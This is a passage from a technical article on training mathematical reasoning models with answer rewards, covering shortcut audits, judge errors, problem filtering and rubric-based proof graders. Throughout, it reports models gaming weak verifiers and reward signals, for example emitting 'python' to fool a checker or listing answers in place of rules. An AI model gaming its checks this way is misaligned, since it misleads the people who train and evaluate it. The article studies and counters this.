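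Wen and colleagues also repeated the training, reaching about 44% accuracy on single attempts, somewhat below the result reported for the original recipe. They called a training question easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts, and hard otherwise. In both groups, the share of right answers with valid derivations rose from the earliest steps, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps. The reward on each separate problem cannot explain this rise, which is their best evidence that valid methods spread from problem to problem. The rise was also slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

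### What an eight-billion-parameter judge can miss

All these figures depend on the model that judged which derivations were valid. Wen and colleagues gave a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the problem and the solution but no reference proof. It judged each solution three times, and they reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority, or all three. They also checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

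Repeated judging helps against careless mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5% of invalid derivations, and a model produces 100 invalid derivations with right answers to one problem. A single round of judging would almost certainly approve at least one of them. If approval required three passing verdicts and their errors were independent, the chance of approving any would be about 1%. But a judge that lacks the knowledge to detect why a lemma fails is likely to miss the error every time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

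Judging errors could explain the trained model's lead if they depend on how a solution reads, but not if they helped both models equally. In another study from the survey, a judge working without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The manual checks focused on cases where the base model had reached a right answer through flawed reasoning. They therefore support the judge's rejections of the base model's work, but are weaker evidence that it was right to approve the trained model's more polished solutions.

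Small judges also make the opposite mistake. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that many models flagged trivial issues, such as unsimplified fractions, as errors. This would penalize untidy solutions more, which could again widen the gap.

### Do shortcuts succeed less often than honest attempts?

The theorem depends on α exceeding β, and the shortcut audit by Ren and colleagues offers a rough test of that condition. For each of eleven models, they recorded how many attempts used a shortcut and how many attempts with and without one reached the right answer. The success rates below follow from their published figures, which cover mathematics, physics and chemistry. "Clean" means only that their judges found no shortcut.

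| Model | Right answers among shortcut attempts | Right answers among clean attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.8% | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 14.4% |

Ren and colleagues report that shortcuts succeeded more often than clean attempts for Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, whereas GPT-4.1's shortcuts earned credit only 7% of the time. The differences for Claude and Qwen are tiny. Each made only about 60 shortcut attempts, so one answer moves the shortcut success rate by more than a percentage point. For eight of the eleven models, clean attempts did better. The safest reading is that a strong model's shortcuts can be about as successful as its clean attempts, which is a concern for anyone relying on a wide gap between α and β.

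These rates still don't measure α and β directly. The clean success rate is probably well below α because clean attempts include derivations with fatal errors. Some shortcuts may also be valid, as the search for six consecutive primes was if the model really did the calculations. The judges also missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions, which makes the difference between the groups less clear.

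Pooling attempts across problems is a deeper difficulty, because the theorem concerns attempts at one problem. Suppose that on an easy problem, shortcuts succeed in 9 of 10 attempts and clean derivations in 54 of 90. On a hard problem, shortcuts succeed in 18 of 90 attempts and clean derivations in 1 of 10. Shortcuts do better on both problems, at 90% against 60% and 20% against 10%. But in the combined totals, shortcuts succeed 27 times in 100 and clean derivations 55 times, because most of the shortcut attempts were on the hard problem and most of the clean ones were on the easy problem. A pooled table can therefore hide cases in which training would reward shortcuts, and it can also make shortcuts appear to be rewarded when they are not.

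Because the audit covered only finished models, it also could not test the conjecture that answer rewards encourage shortcuts. Ren and colleagues say the natural next step is a controlled training experiment.

### What training experiments have found

Ding and colleagues had already tracked the share of right-answer solutions that contain invalid steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer rewards and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to look for those steps. Accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed at around 30% throughout training. This matches the single-problem arithmetic but conflicts with the rise that Wen and colleagues saw. Both teams used the same collection of training problems, but their policies and judges differed, and nobody has isolated which difference explains the conflicting results.

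When Ding and colleagues treated flawed solutions with right answers as wrong, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended with a better score on AIME 2024. Their method therefore gives a reward of 1 to a right answer with no detected flaw, 0 to a right answer with a flaw, and −1 to a wrong answer. While wrong answers outnumber unflawed solutions, the group's mean reward is negative, so a flawed solution still earns a positive advantage. Once unflawed solutions outnumber wrong answers, the mean becomes positive and training discourages flawed solutions.

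In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks with answer rewards. They cut the model's reasoning off at successive points, forced an answer each time and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They call the average change the causal importance of the reasoning. They also had a second model work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question, and counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model's two answers agreed.

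Training generally raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, the final causal importance was close to zero, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the reasoning. A good derivation then makes the right answer no more likely than a bad one, α roughly equals β, and the reward does not favor good derivations. As a check, Yu and colleagues trained models to answer immediately, which worked about as well as training with reasoning on tasks where both measures ended low.

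One remedy was to train the model on a few worked explanations before reinforcement learning. On eight of the worst tasks, 64 explanations raised final causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4. The other remedy was to add either measure to the answer reward, which improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. However, neither measure tests whether a derivation is valid. The worst tasks were puzzles such as rotating a grid of numbers, whereas on a geometry task, training made the reasoning more important to the answer. The results show that models trained on answer rewards can give answers that depend little on their reasoning, but not how often this happens on competition mathematics.

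Faulty tests in programming are a closer parallel to the memorized answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies tests that accept the same wrong program on every attempt. Random grading errors average out over training, but this error rewards the same wrong program every time. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points and left accuracy on other problems essentially unchanged. The share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 steps.

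Shortcuts that work across many problems are more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment from the survey, a checker wrongly rewarded replies containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trick worked only half the time, the policy did not adopt it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models on logic puzzles, and only the one whose checker ignored the underlying rule learned to list answers instead of finding rules. The mathematical counterpart would be a guessing habit that is rewarded on every problem with a small whole-number answer. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 42% of attempts at one set of hard mathematics problems but only 16% at a set of physics problems with symbolic answers. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that whole numbers are easier to search for.

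Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025, and models from other families gained little or got worse. A higher score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the answer reward.

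### When a trainer can rely on the answer

An answer reward is reasonable when the problem does not reveal its answer and invalid attempts rarely reach it. A trainer can test the second condition before training by sampling many attempts at each of a few dozen problems and asking a mathematician to mark which derivations are valid. On any one problem, α exceeds β exactly when valid derivations are more common among the right answers than among the wrong ones. This comparison has to be made separately for each problem, because pooling results across problems can reverse it.

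The share of valid derivations among right answers also indicates how much the reward can achieve. At 95%, an answer check is easy to run and a fairly good substitute for a proof grader. At 43%, training can remove every wrong answer and still leave most solutions without a valid derivation, unless the policy carries over valid methods from other problems. If the policy almost never produces a valid derivation, the reward has little to reinforce, and training should start with easier problems or a few worked explanations.

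Answer rewards are most useful early, while many attempts still fail. Once nearly every answer is right, the remaining differences lie in the derivations, and only a grader that reads them can supply a signal. A trainer should keep marking fresh samples throughout training, since both the policy's behavior and the judge's error rates change. If accuracy rises while the share of right answers with valid derivations stays flat, as in the run by Ding and colleagues, the reward should be changed. For a problem that begins "prove that", the reward has to be based on the derivation from the start of training.

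## Preparing problems whose answers cannot be recalled or guessed

Before building any grader, a trainer can reduce the reward from shortcuts by choosing or changing problems so that their answers are hard to reach without a valid derivation. Rewarding correct answers favors valid derivations only when invalid attempts reach the right answer less often than valid ones (β below α, in the notation above).

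### Answer format

A blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time on a four-option question. *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of problems for reinforcement learning, detects these questions with a language model and by searching for patterns, such as the options A, B, C and D in order. *Magistral* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, rewrites multiple-choice problems without the options, which also makes them harder.

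The developer Reflection describes a broader filter in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), applied to over a million mathematics and science problems. The filter also removes questions whose wording suggests a few candidate answers, questions about quantities with few possible values (such as the rank of a matrix), and questions whose answer is unusually common across the collection, such as 0, 1 or π. Reflection says it is concerned that such questions teach a model to guess in its reasoning.

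Among the remaining problems, those with formulas as answers may be less prone to shortcuts than those with whole-number answers. Ren and colleagues found few shortcuts on the physics set, which has symbolic answers, even though it is among the hardest sets they used. On the other sets, shortcuts tended to become more common as problems got harder, rising from 2.2% of attempts on textbook problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on frontier problems. The sets also differ in subject, so a cleaner test would give a model the same problems in both formats.

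Changing the answer format doesn't always prevent guessing. When Claude counted the positive solutions of (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab, it found the only pair by trial. Asking for the pair instead of the count would rule out a blind guess of "one", but Claude would still have passed by giving the pair it found.

### Problems a model can answer without reasoning

Mang and colleagues' probe, which made a model answer without reasoning, can also serve as a filter. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) removes every problem that small models, answering without thinking, get right on any of eight tries. Eight tries catch the problems whose answers are easiest to guess but miss many whose answers are guessed less often. The table assumes independent tries and a training group of 64 attempts.

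| Chance that one guess is right | Chance that eight tries expose the problem | Expected lucky guesses in a group of 64, if every attempt is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 32 |
| 20% | 83% | 12.8 |
| 5% | 34% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.6 |

Rare successes matter because GRPO rewards them heavily. If 3 of 64 attempts are right, each receives an advantage of about +4.5, whether it used a valid derivation or a guess. If a model can guess a problem's answer 5% of the time, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of seeing at least one correct guess. But a stricter filter also removes more problems, and the probe results suggest that the loss could be large.

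*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) selects test problems by a different rule. It removes problems that a model answers directly with a low but non-zero success rate, for example below 5%, and keeps those the model usually gets right, on the grounds that they are probably easy enough to solve by valid reasoning. Removing both kinds is safer for training, since a high success rate can also mean that the model has memorized the answer.

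These filters test only whether a model can produce the answer immediately. No model is likely to name six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product without working them out, so that problem would pass the filter even though a model can solve it by numerical search. A small model may also fail to recall answers that a larger policy can, so the trainer should run the filter on the policy itself.

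### Rewritten and new problems

New problems reduce the chance that the policy has seen the answer. In Reflection's pipeline for university mathematics, a language model designs courses in 38 areas, lists several thousand concepts from them, and writes questions that combine these concepts. Each question must have a numerical or closed-form answer. The model then solves its own question and revises the question if it finds a solution of one or two lines. Its solution must also use every stated premise, which helps expose unnecessary conditions. For harder problems, independent solvers look for ambiguities, errors and unintended shortcuts, because the model that wrote a question may overlook them.

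New problems can have wrong stored answers, and training would then penalize valid derivations. Reflection drops questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one, since this often indicates a wrong stored answer. *Magistral* drops problems on which most samples agree with each other but not with the stored answer. Reflection also removes questions with missing information, because a model could be rewarded for correctly assuming what is missing.

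Rewriting a problem can make its answer easier to recall. Reflection's example turns "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" into a question asking for the moment of inertia. The answer, ½MR², is in standard mechanics textbooks, so a model can earn the reward by remembering the formula instead of deriving it. Reflection's filter against recitable answers should remove this question.

Both developers discard proof problems that they cannot turn into questions with checkable answers. This keeps the grader simple, but the model gets no direct practice at proving a stated conclusion.

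### Theorems that may be false

Another way to use theorems is to hide whether they are true. *DeepTheorem* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 121,000 theorems of roughly olympiad difficulty, written in ordinary mathematical language. A language model then wrote a false variant of each theorem by negating it with as few changes as possible. For example, x = y might become x < y. This doubled the collection to 242,000 statements.

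In training, the policy receives one statement, writes an argument, and ends with "proved" or "disproved". The reward is 1 if that word matches the stored verdict and 0 otherwise. This is still answer-matching, and a blind guess earns full reward half the time.

The evaluation is stricter. Each test theorem has about three variants, and the model gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly. For k independent variants, blind guessing succeeds with probability

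$$P(\text{all correct}) = 2^{-k}$$

The chance of guessing correctly on every variant of a theorem is 12.5% for three variants and about 0.1% for ten. The actual chance scores on the three test sets were 17.4%, 11.2% and 15.4%, because the number of variants differs between theorems.

The factor 2⁻ᵏ protects the test score but not the training reward, which covers one statement at a time. A trainer could ask for k verdicts in one attempt and give the reward only if all are right, but the factor would still hold only if the variants were independent. A model that knows that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values can guess both correctly half the time instead of a quarter. For two fixed real numbers x and y, exactly one of x = y, x < y and x > y is true, so a guess consistent with this gets all three verdicts right one time in three instead of one in eight.

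Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on their collection with training the same base models to imitate its written proofs. They also had GPT-4o score the arguments, giving 40% of the weight to logical validity, 30% to completeness, 20% to the correctness of the conclusion and 10% to clarity. These are the averages over the three test sets:

| Model | Verdicts after imitation | Verdicts after reinforcement learning | Proof score after imitation | Proof score after reinforcement learning |
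|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.8% | 35.9% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0% | 38.5% | 19.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 47.2% | 25.2% | 34.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved both the verdict scores and the proof scores of the two larger models. The smallest model's verdict score rose eight points but its proof score did not improve, as one would expect if it had learned to recognize true statements without learning to prove them. The proof scores are uncertain because GPT-4o, which graded the proofs, scored only 24.9% on the verdicts itself, so it often could not solve the problems whose proofs it was judging.

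Adding more variants does not stop a model from judging by plausibility. If it can tell that a statement looks false, it can write "disproved" under any argument. The 2⁻ᵏ chance of passing k variants applies only to a model with no idea which statements are true. A model that always judged plausibility correctly would pass every variant without proving anything, and one that judged each variant correctly 95% of the time would pass three independent variants 86% of the time and ten 60% of the time.

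One of the paper's examples, which Zhang and colleagues say they did not cherry-pick, has this weakness. In it, P is a polynomial of degree n > 1 with integer coefficients, and Q is the polynomial obtained by applying P k times. The model has to prove or disprove that more than n integers satisfy Q(x) = x. A well-known olympiad problem asks for a proof that at most n integers do, so a model can get the verdict by recalling that problem.

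The model's disproof assumes without proof that P has at most n integer preperiodic points, which are integers that eventually enter a cycle when P is applied repeatedly. This is false because x² − 2 has degree n = 2 but five such points (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2). Zhang and colleagues call the disproof "clear and correct", and it earns full reward for its final word.

The negation also made the task much easier. The olympiad theorem covers every such polynomial, but a single counterexample refutes the new statement. For P(x) = x² + 1, the value is always greater than x, so applying P repeatedly never returns to the starting number, and no integer satisfies Q(x) = x. To preserve the difficulty, the false variant should say that Q(x) = x has more than n integer solutions for *some* such polynomial. Refuting that requires proving the original theorem.

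### Renaming the objects in a puzzle

In some tasks, the answer is a general rule, which a checker can test on a second version of the problem. Helff and colleagues used logic puzzles that describe each train's cars and label it eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and goes east while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east.

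An ordinary checker, which Helff and colleagues call extensional, runs the rule on the given trains and compares the labels. It would also accept the single line "train0 is eastbound", which contains no rule. Their isomorphic checker runs the same output on a logically identical puzzle that renames the trains and cars, so train0 and train1 become t1 and t2, but keeps colors and other properties the same. The red-car rule still works, but the line about train0 fails because no object has that name. An output that passes the first check but fails the second is a shortcut.

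This test also exposes lists written as general rules. GPT-5 wrote a rule that classified a train as eastbound if it had any of several individually named cars. Those cars merely identify the eastbound trains.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 took shortcuts on 4 of them and GPT-5 nano on 368. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Most shortcuts occurred on the harder puzzles. The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without reinforcement learning on checkable answers, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, took no shortcuts.

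This pattern does not show that such training always causes shortcuts, since Olmo 3, an open model trained this way, took none at either of the two sizes tested. Olmo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, took 13. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, and the classification of the GPT models is based on presumed training methods.

The controlled experiment is stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker used for reward. They scored both copies with both checkers, out of a maximum of 10. In the run rewarded by the extensional checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the run rewarded by the isomorphic checker,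 the gap stayed near zero. This shows that the weaker extensional checker can produce the shortcut, though the evidence comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

Renaming helps here because the output is a rule that a program can run again. It doesn't help with a problem whose answer is 468, because 468 is correct whatever the points and variables are called. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is to ask for a general formula and test it on new values. This would expose an answer memorized for one value, but a correctly guessed formula would pass every test.

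### Formal statements that contain the answer

Proof assistants check the derivation, but the formal statement often contains the answer. If a contest problem is to find the largest possible value of some quantity and the answer is 12, the formal version may be to prove that the largest value is 12. Provers can then skip finding the answer, which human contestants have to do. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the statement leaves blanks for both the answer and the proof, and the system must fill in the answer before proving it.

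Specialists in Lean rewrote two standard benchmarks in this form. Nearly 200 of the 244 problems in MiniF2F-Hard ask for an answer, as do 70 of the 149 in FIMO-Hard. The rest were already proof problems. The specialists also corrected about 35 statements that did not match the original problems. With such a mismatch, an Easy Mode proof can prove less than the contest required.

The Discover and Prove system separates finding the answer from proving it. A general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, solves the problem in ordinary language, checking and correcting its solution up to 30 times, and then writes the answer into the formal statement. A specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, has 32 attempts to prove this Easy Mode statement in Lean. The last column shows the prover's results when the benchmark itself supplied the answers.

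| Benchmark | Right answers found | Answer problems proved | All problems proved in Hard Mode | All problems proved in Easy Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 293 of 340 | 19 of 340 | 36 of 660 | 43 of 660 |
| CombiBench | 32 of 45 | 1 of 45 | 9 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| MiniF2F | 197 of 197 | 168 of 197 | 201 of 244 | 215 of 244 |
| FIMO | 43 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 3 of 149 | 4 of 149 |

On PutnamBench, the system found 86% of the answers but proved fewer than 6% of the answer problems. Much of this gap reflects the prover's weakness, because it solved only 43 of the 660 problems even when it was given every answer. The gap therefore doesn't show that the unproved answers were guesses. Liu and colleagues cite another system, Seed-Prover, that solves more than half of PutnamBench. They also warn that GPT-OSS-120B may have seen the problems in training, so some of the answers may come from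 memory.

Leaving the answer blank creates a new shortcut. If the task is to find all integers with some property, a system can fill the answer blank with "the set of all integers with that property", which makes the proof trivial. Lean accepts it because the statement is true. Liu and colleagues often saw this copying when one model filled in both the answer and the proof, and they removed such proofs by hand. In their own system, the prover never sees the answer blank. A trainer using Hard Mode should still check that the answer is explicit, such as a list of numbers or a closed formula.

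A prover can also recall the proof of a familiar theorem. Li (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* by altering the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced names such as "add" with increasingly random strings, at six levels from the original names to complete scrambling, and gave the models all the definitions and earlier theorems they needed. Five models each tried every exercise five times at each level. Lean checked every proof, so Li could test the models' dependence on familiar names without relying on a model to judge validity.

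GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were significantly less accurate on the renamed exercises. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant change in accuracy, though the names may still have affected them. All five models took longer. Li attributes the delay to the models having to reconstruct what the symbols mean, but random strings also take more tokens to read and write, which could account for some of it. The renamed exercises also keep the logical structure of arithmetic, so a model could recognize them without the names, though none explicitly did.

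### A procedure for preparing the set

These methods suggest the following order of work:

1. Remove or rewrite questions with few possible answers, and ask for a formula or an explicit object where the problem allows it.
2. Have the policy answer each remaining problem many times without reasoning, and drop those it gets right too often. The threshold depends on how many problems the trainer can afford to lose.
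3. Add new problems, have independent solvers look for short routes, and check the stored answers.
4. Turn some theorems into true-or-false tasks, and check that each false variant is about as hard to refute as the original is to prove.
5. Where the output is a rule or formula, test it on renamed objects or new values.
6. In formal problems, leave the answer blank and reject any answer that only restates the question.

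The trainer should then repeat the earlier test on a small sample, with a mathematician marking which right answers have valid derivations. If few do, the problems still reward shortcuts, or the policy is making errors that happen not to affect the answer. Better problems cannot prevent such errors. A model is unlikely to guess 115/256, the answer to the octagon problem, but the base model reached it through miscounts that canceled out.

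## Scoring written proofs against rubrics and reference solutions

Only a grader that reads the solution can catch miscounts that cancel out. A general-purpose language model can grade this way, and it does better when given a rubric or a reference solution, which is a correct proof of the same statement. Olympiad markers call a rubric with points attached a marking scheme.

### Marking a short proof

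Suppose the task is to show that all positive numbers x, y, z and t with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt also satisfy x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt. Let S be the sum of the four numbers, P their product and Q the sum of their squares. The condition is then 2S ≥ P, and the goal is Q ≥ P. Here is a flawed proof:

1. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so S ≥ 4∜P.
2. Substituting this into the condition gives 8∜P ≥ P, so P is at most 16.
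3. The same inequality, applied to the squares, gives Q ≥ 4√P.
4. Since P is at most 16, 4√P ≥ P, and therefore Q ≥ P.

The bad substitution in step 2 comes from a model's solution in the appendix to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), and the later steps finish it in the obvious way. The substitution fails because 4∜P and P/2 are both lower bounds for S, so either could be larger. The numbers 100, 1, 1 and 2 satisfy the condition, since twice their sum is 208 and their product is 200, which is far above 16.

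A correct proof can treat two cases. If P is at most 16, steps 3 and 4 work. If P is greater than 16, the condition gives S ≥ P/2, and Q is always at least S²/4, so Q ≥ P²/16, which is more than P. A seven-point rubric based on this proof might have four lines:

| Rubric line | Points available | Flawed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Proves Q ≥ P when P is at most 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the condition to prove Q ≥ P when P is greater than 16 | 4 | 0 |
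| Shows that the argument covers every permitted choice of numbers | 1 | 0 |
| If the conclusion depends on a false claim, the total cannot exceed 3 | Cap | No effect |

The flawed proof scores 2 out of 7. A grader who believed step 2 would give it 7, because a case that cannot occur needs no proof. The cap would not help, since it applies only if the grader notices that the claim is false. A safer rubric would include a rule for this specific mistake, such as "no credit for claiming that P is always at most 16".

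The expert who marked the model's original solution gave it 0, since olympiad markers often give no points for routine progress. The automatic grader that Luong and colleagues tested repeated the false substitution in its verdict as if the step were valid.

### What the reference and the rubric each add

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reference solutions and rubrics help graders score proofs. It used 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems, and experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics from reference solutions. Each rubric lists steps that earn points, observations that earn none, and deductions. The table shows how far two graders' scores were from the experts' scores. A positive bias means the grader's scores were too high.

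| Help given | o3: average error | o3: bias | DeepSeek-R1: average error | DeepSeek-R1: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| Rubric | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

Most of the reduction in grading error came from the rubric. DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from a reference solution alone, perhaps because the solution doesn't specify which steps matter or how much each is worth. Only one of the six graders tested, o3, had a smaller error with both the rubric and a reference solution than with the rubric alone, and that difference is within the margin of error.

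Without a reference solution or rubric, o3 scored the weakest proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too high on average. It gave one Putnam proof full marks and called it essentially correct. With the reference solution and rubric, it found that a central inequality fails and gave the same proof 1 point.

ProofGrader, the grader that Ma and colleagues recommend, takes the median score from five runs of o3, each given a rubric and a reference solution. Its average error is 0.93 points, and 77.7% of its scores are within a point of the experts'. Two experts marking the same proof were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

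These results are probably optimistic for a new problem, because the experts marked with the same rubrics and could consult a model's judgment. When Gemini wrote new rubrics from the same prompt, the error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 to 1.16.

In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) also found that rubrics help more than reference solutions. In their system, Gemini 2.5 Pro groups known solutions by method, picks the group closest to the proof, identifies the main ideas in that group's solution, writes a rubric and then grades the proof. On solutions to two 2025 olympiads, the average error was 2.32 points without help, 2.27 with a similar reference solution, and 1.49 with the full procedure. A version that awards points for reaching intermediate results reduced the error to 1.26. Averaging repeated runs of the unaided grader did not produce a similar gain, so more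 computation alone does not explain the improvement.

Changing what a rubric demands may have less effect. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 Pro graded university-level proofs under two rubrics, one covering general logical soundness and the other also penalizing advanced theorems used without derivation. Its scores had a correlation with experts' scores of 0.69 under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions bring little benefit.

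However, the experts had marked only by the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second faithfully should have agreed with them less. The result suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro applied much the same standard under both rubrics. It does not contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared grading with a rubric to grading without one.

### Allowing for other methods

The four-line rubric above would rule out a valid proof. For every permitted choice of numbers, Q ≥ P²/16 and Q² ≥ 16P. Multiplying these inequalities gives Q³ ≥ P³, so Q ≥ P. This proof never separates the cases, so a grader who read the rubric's first two lines literally would give it no points for either.

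One remedy is to write rubric lines as facts to establish, without prescribing a method. Mang and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that four points form a square. Their rubric gives most of its points for verifying properties that are sufficient for a square, whether the solver uses sides and angles or diagonals. Proving only that the four sides are equal would not earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus that isn't a square.

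When a problem has several known solutions, Ma and colleagues' rubric also lists a separate chain of steps for each, and the grader counts only the highest-scoring chain. They instruct the grader to treat the rubric as advice and to match each step of an unfamiliar proof to the rubric line with the same logical role.

An expert who reviewed the machine-written rubrics complained that they gave partial credit for following the official solution. On one problem, the human rubric had instead based partial credit on how strong a bound the contestant proved, regardless of method.

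Flexible instructions gave the stronger grader, o3, a smaller average error than strict ones (0.96 against 1.10), but strict instructions worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34). Ma and colleagues suggest that weaker graders need firmer guidance to stop them from giving too much credit.

Even with a flexible rubric, a grader can misgrade a proof that uses a new method. Luong and colleagues describe a geometry proof whose approach was not covered by the reference solution or the guidelines. Its main lemma was false as stated because it left out a condition, but adding the condition made it easy to prove. A human expert gave the solution 6 out of 7, and the automatic grader gave it 0.

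### Training a small model to apply rubrics

Running a large model on every solution during training takes a lot of compute. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to train a much smaller scorer, the Rubric Reward Model, in three phases.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini write a ten-point rubric for each problem, with instructions to avoid vague criteria such as "rigor" and describe observable actions. The criteria target the errors in the classification described earlier, for example by requiring a check before a division or an explicit link between steps. The researchers discarded problems on which Gemini's own final answer was wrong.

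That filter is itself answer-matching, so Gemini may have written rubrics for problems it could not properly solve. In a separate check, human annotators found that 8 of 27 Gemini solutions reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. These questions were unusually likely to produce such solutions, because Mang and colleagues had chosen ones that a smaller model answered correctly only by unsound reasoning.

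**Collecting scored solutions.** Gemini and a small baseline model wrote solutions, and Gemini scored each one from 0 to 10 against its rubric. Weighted sampling kept any one range of scores from dominating the data. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores and judged 12 too high and 7 too low.

**Training the scorer.** Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate Gemini's analyses and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching the scores:

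$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

During training, the scorer receives a reward of 0.8 if it gives a solution 7 where Gemini gave 9. Once trained, it takes the problem, the rubric and a solution as input, and its score divided by 10 is the policy's reward.

Mang and colleagues compared three ways to detect solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the unsound solutions and raises few false alarms.

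| Detector | Help or training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Reward Model | A rubric for each problem, and training on Gemini's scores | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-4B as a general error-finder | A list of the six error types | 0.549 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a step checker | Its original training on step-by-step rewards | 0.381 |

The Rubric Reward Model did best, but it was the only one with both a rubric and training on Gemini's scores. As Mang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not show how much each contributed to its lead.

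Its scores are still informative. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% were unsound, compared with 17.6% of those it scored 10. When used as a reward, it gives full marks to some unsound solutions, and a policy may learn to produce more of them.

### Results of training on rubric scores

Mang and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, to train two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on the same 9,000 problems with the same settings. One copy received an answer reward, and the other received the rubric score as its reward.

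They then measured Verified Pass@N, which is like CoT-Pass@K but with Gemini judging the reasoning. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% (about 8 of the 30 problems) after training on answers and 62.6% (about 19) after training on rubric scores. Ordinary Pass@1024 also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the better reasoning did not come with fewer right answers.

The mix of errors changed too:

| Error in solutions with right answers | After answer reward | After rubric reward |
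|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps (unexplained jumps) | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors irrelevant to the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in irrelevant errors to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make mistakes. A trainer would probably accept that increase in exchange for fewer unexplained jumps. But the counts exclude every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected the errors in those solutions. The 71% fall in unexplained jumps therefore covers only errors that this kind of reward can detect.

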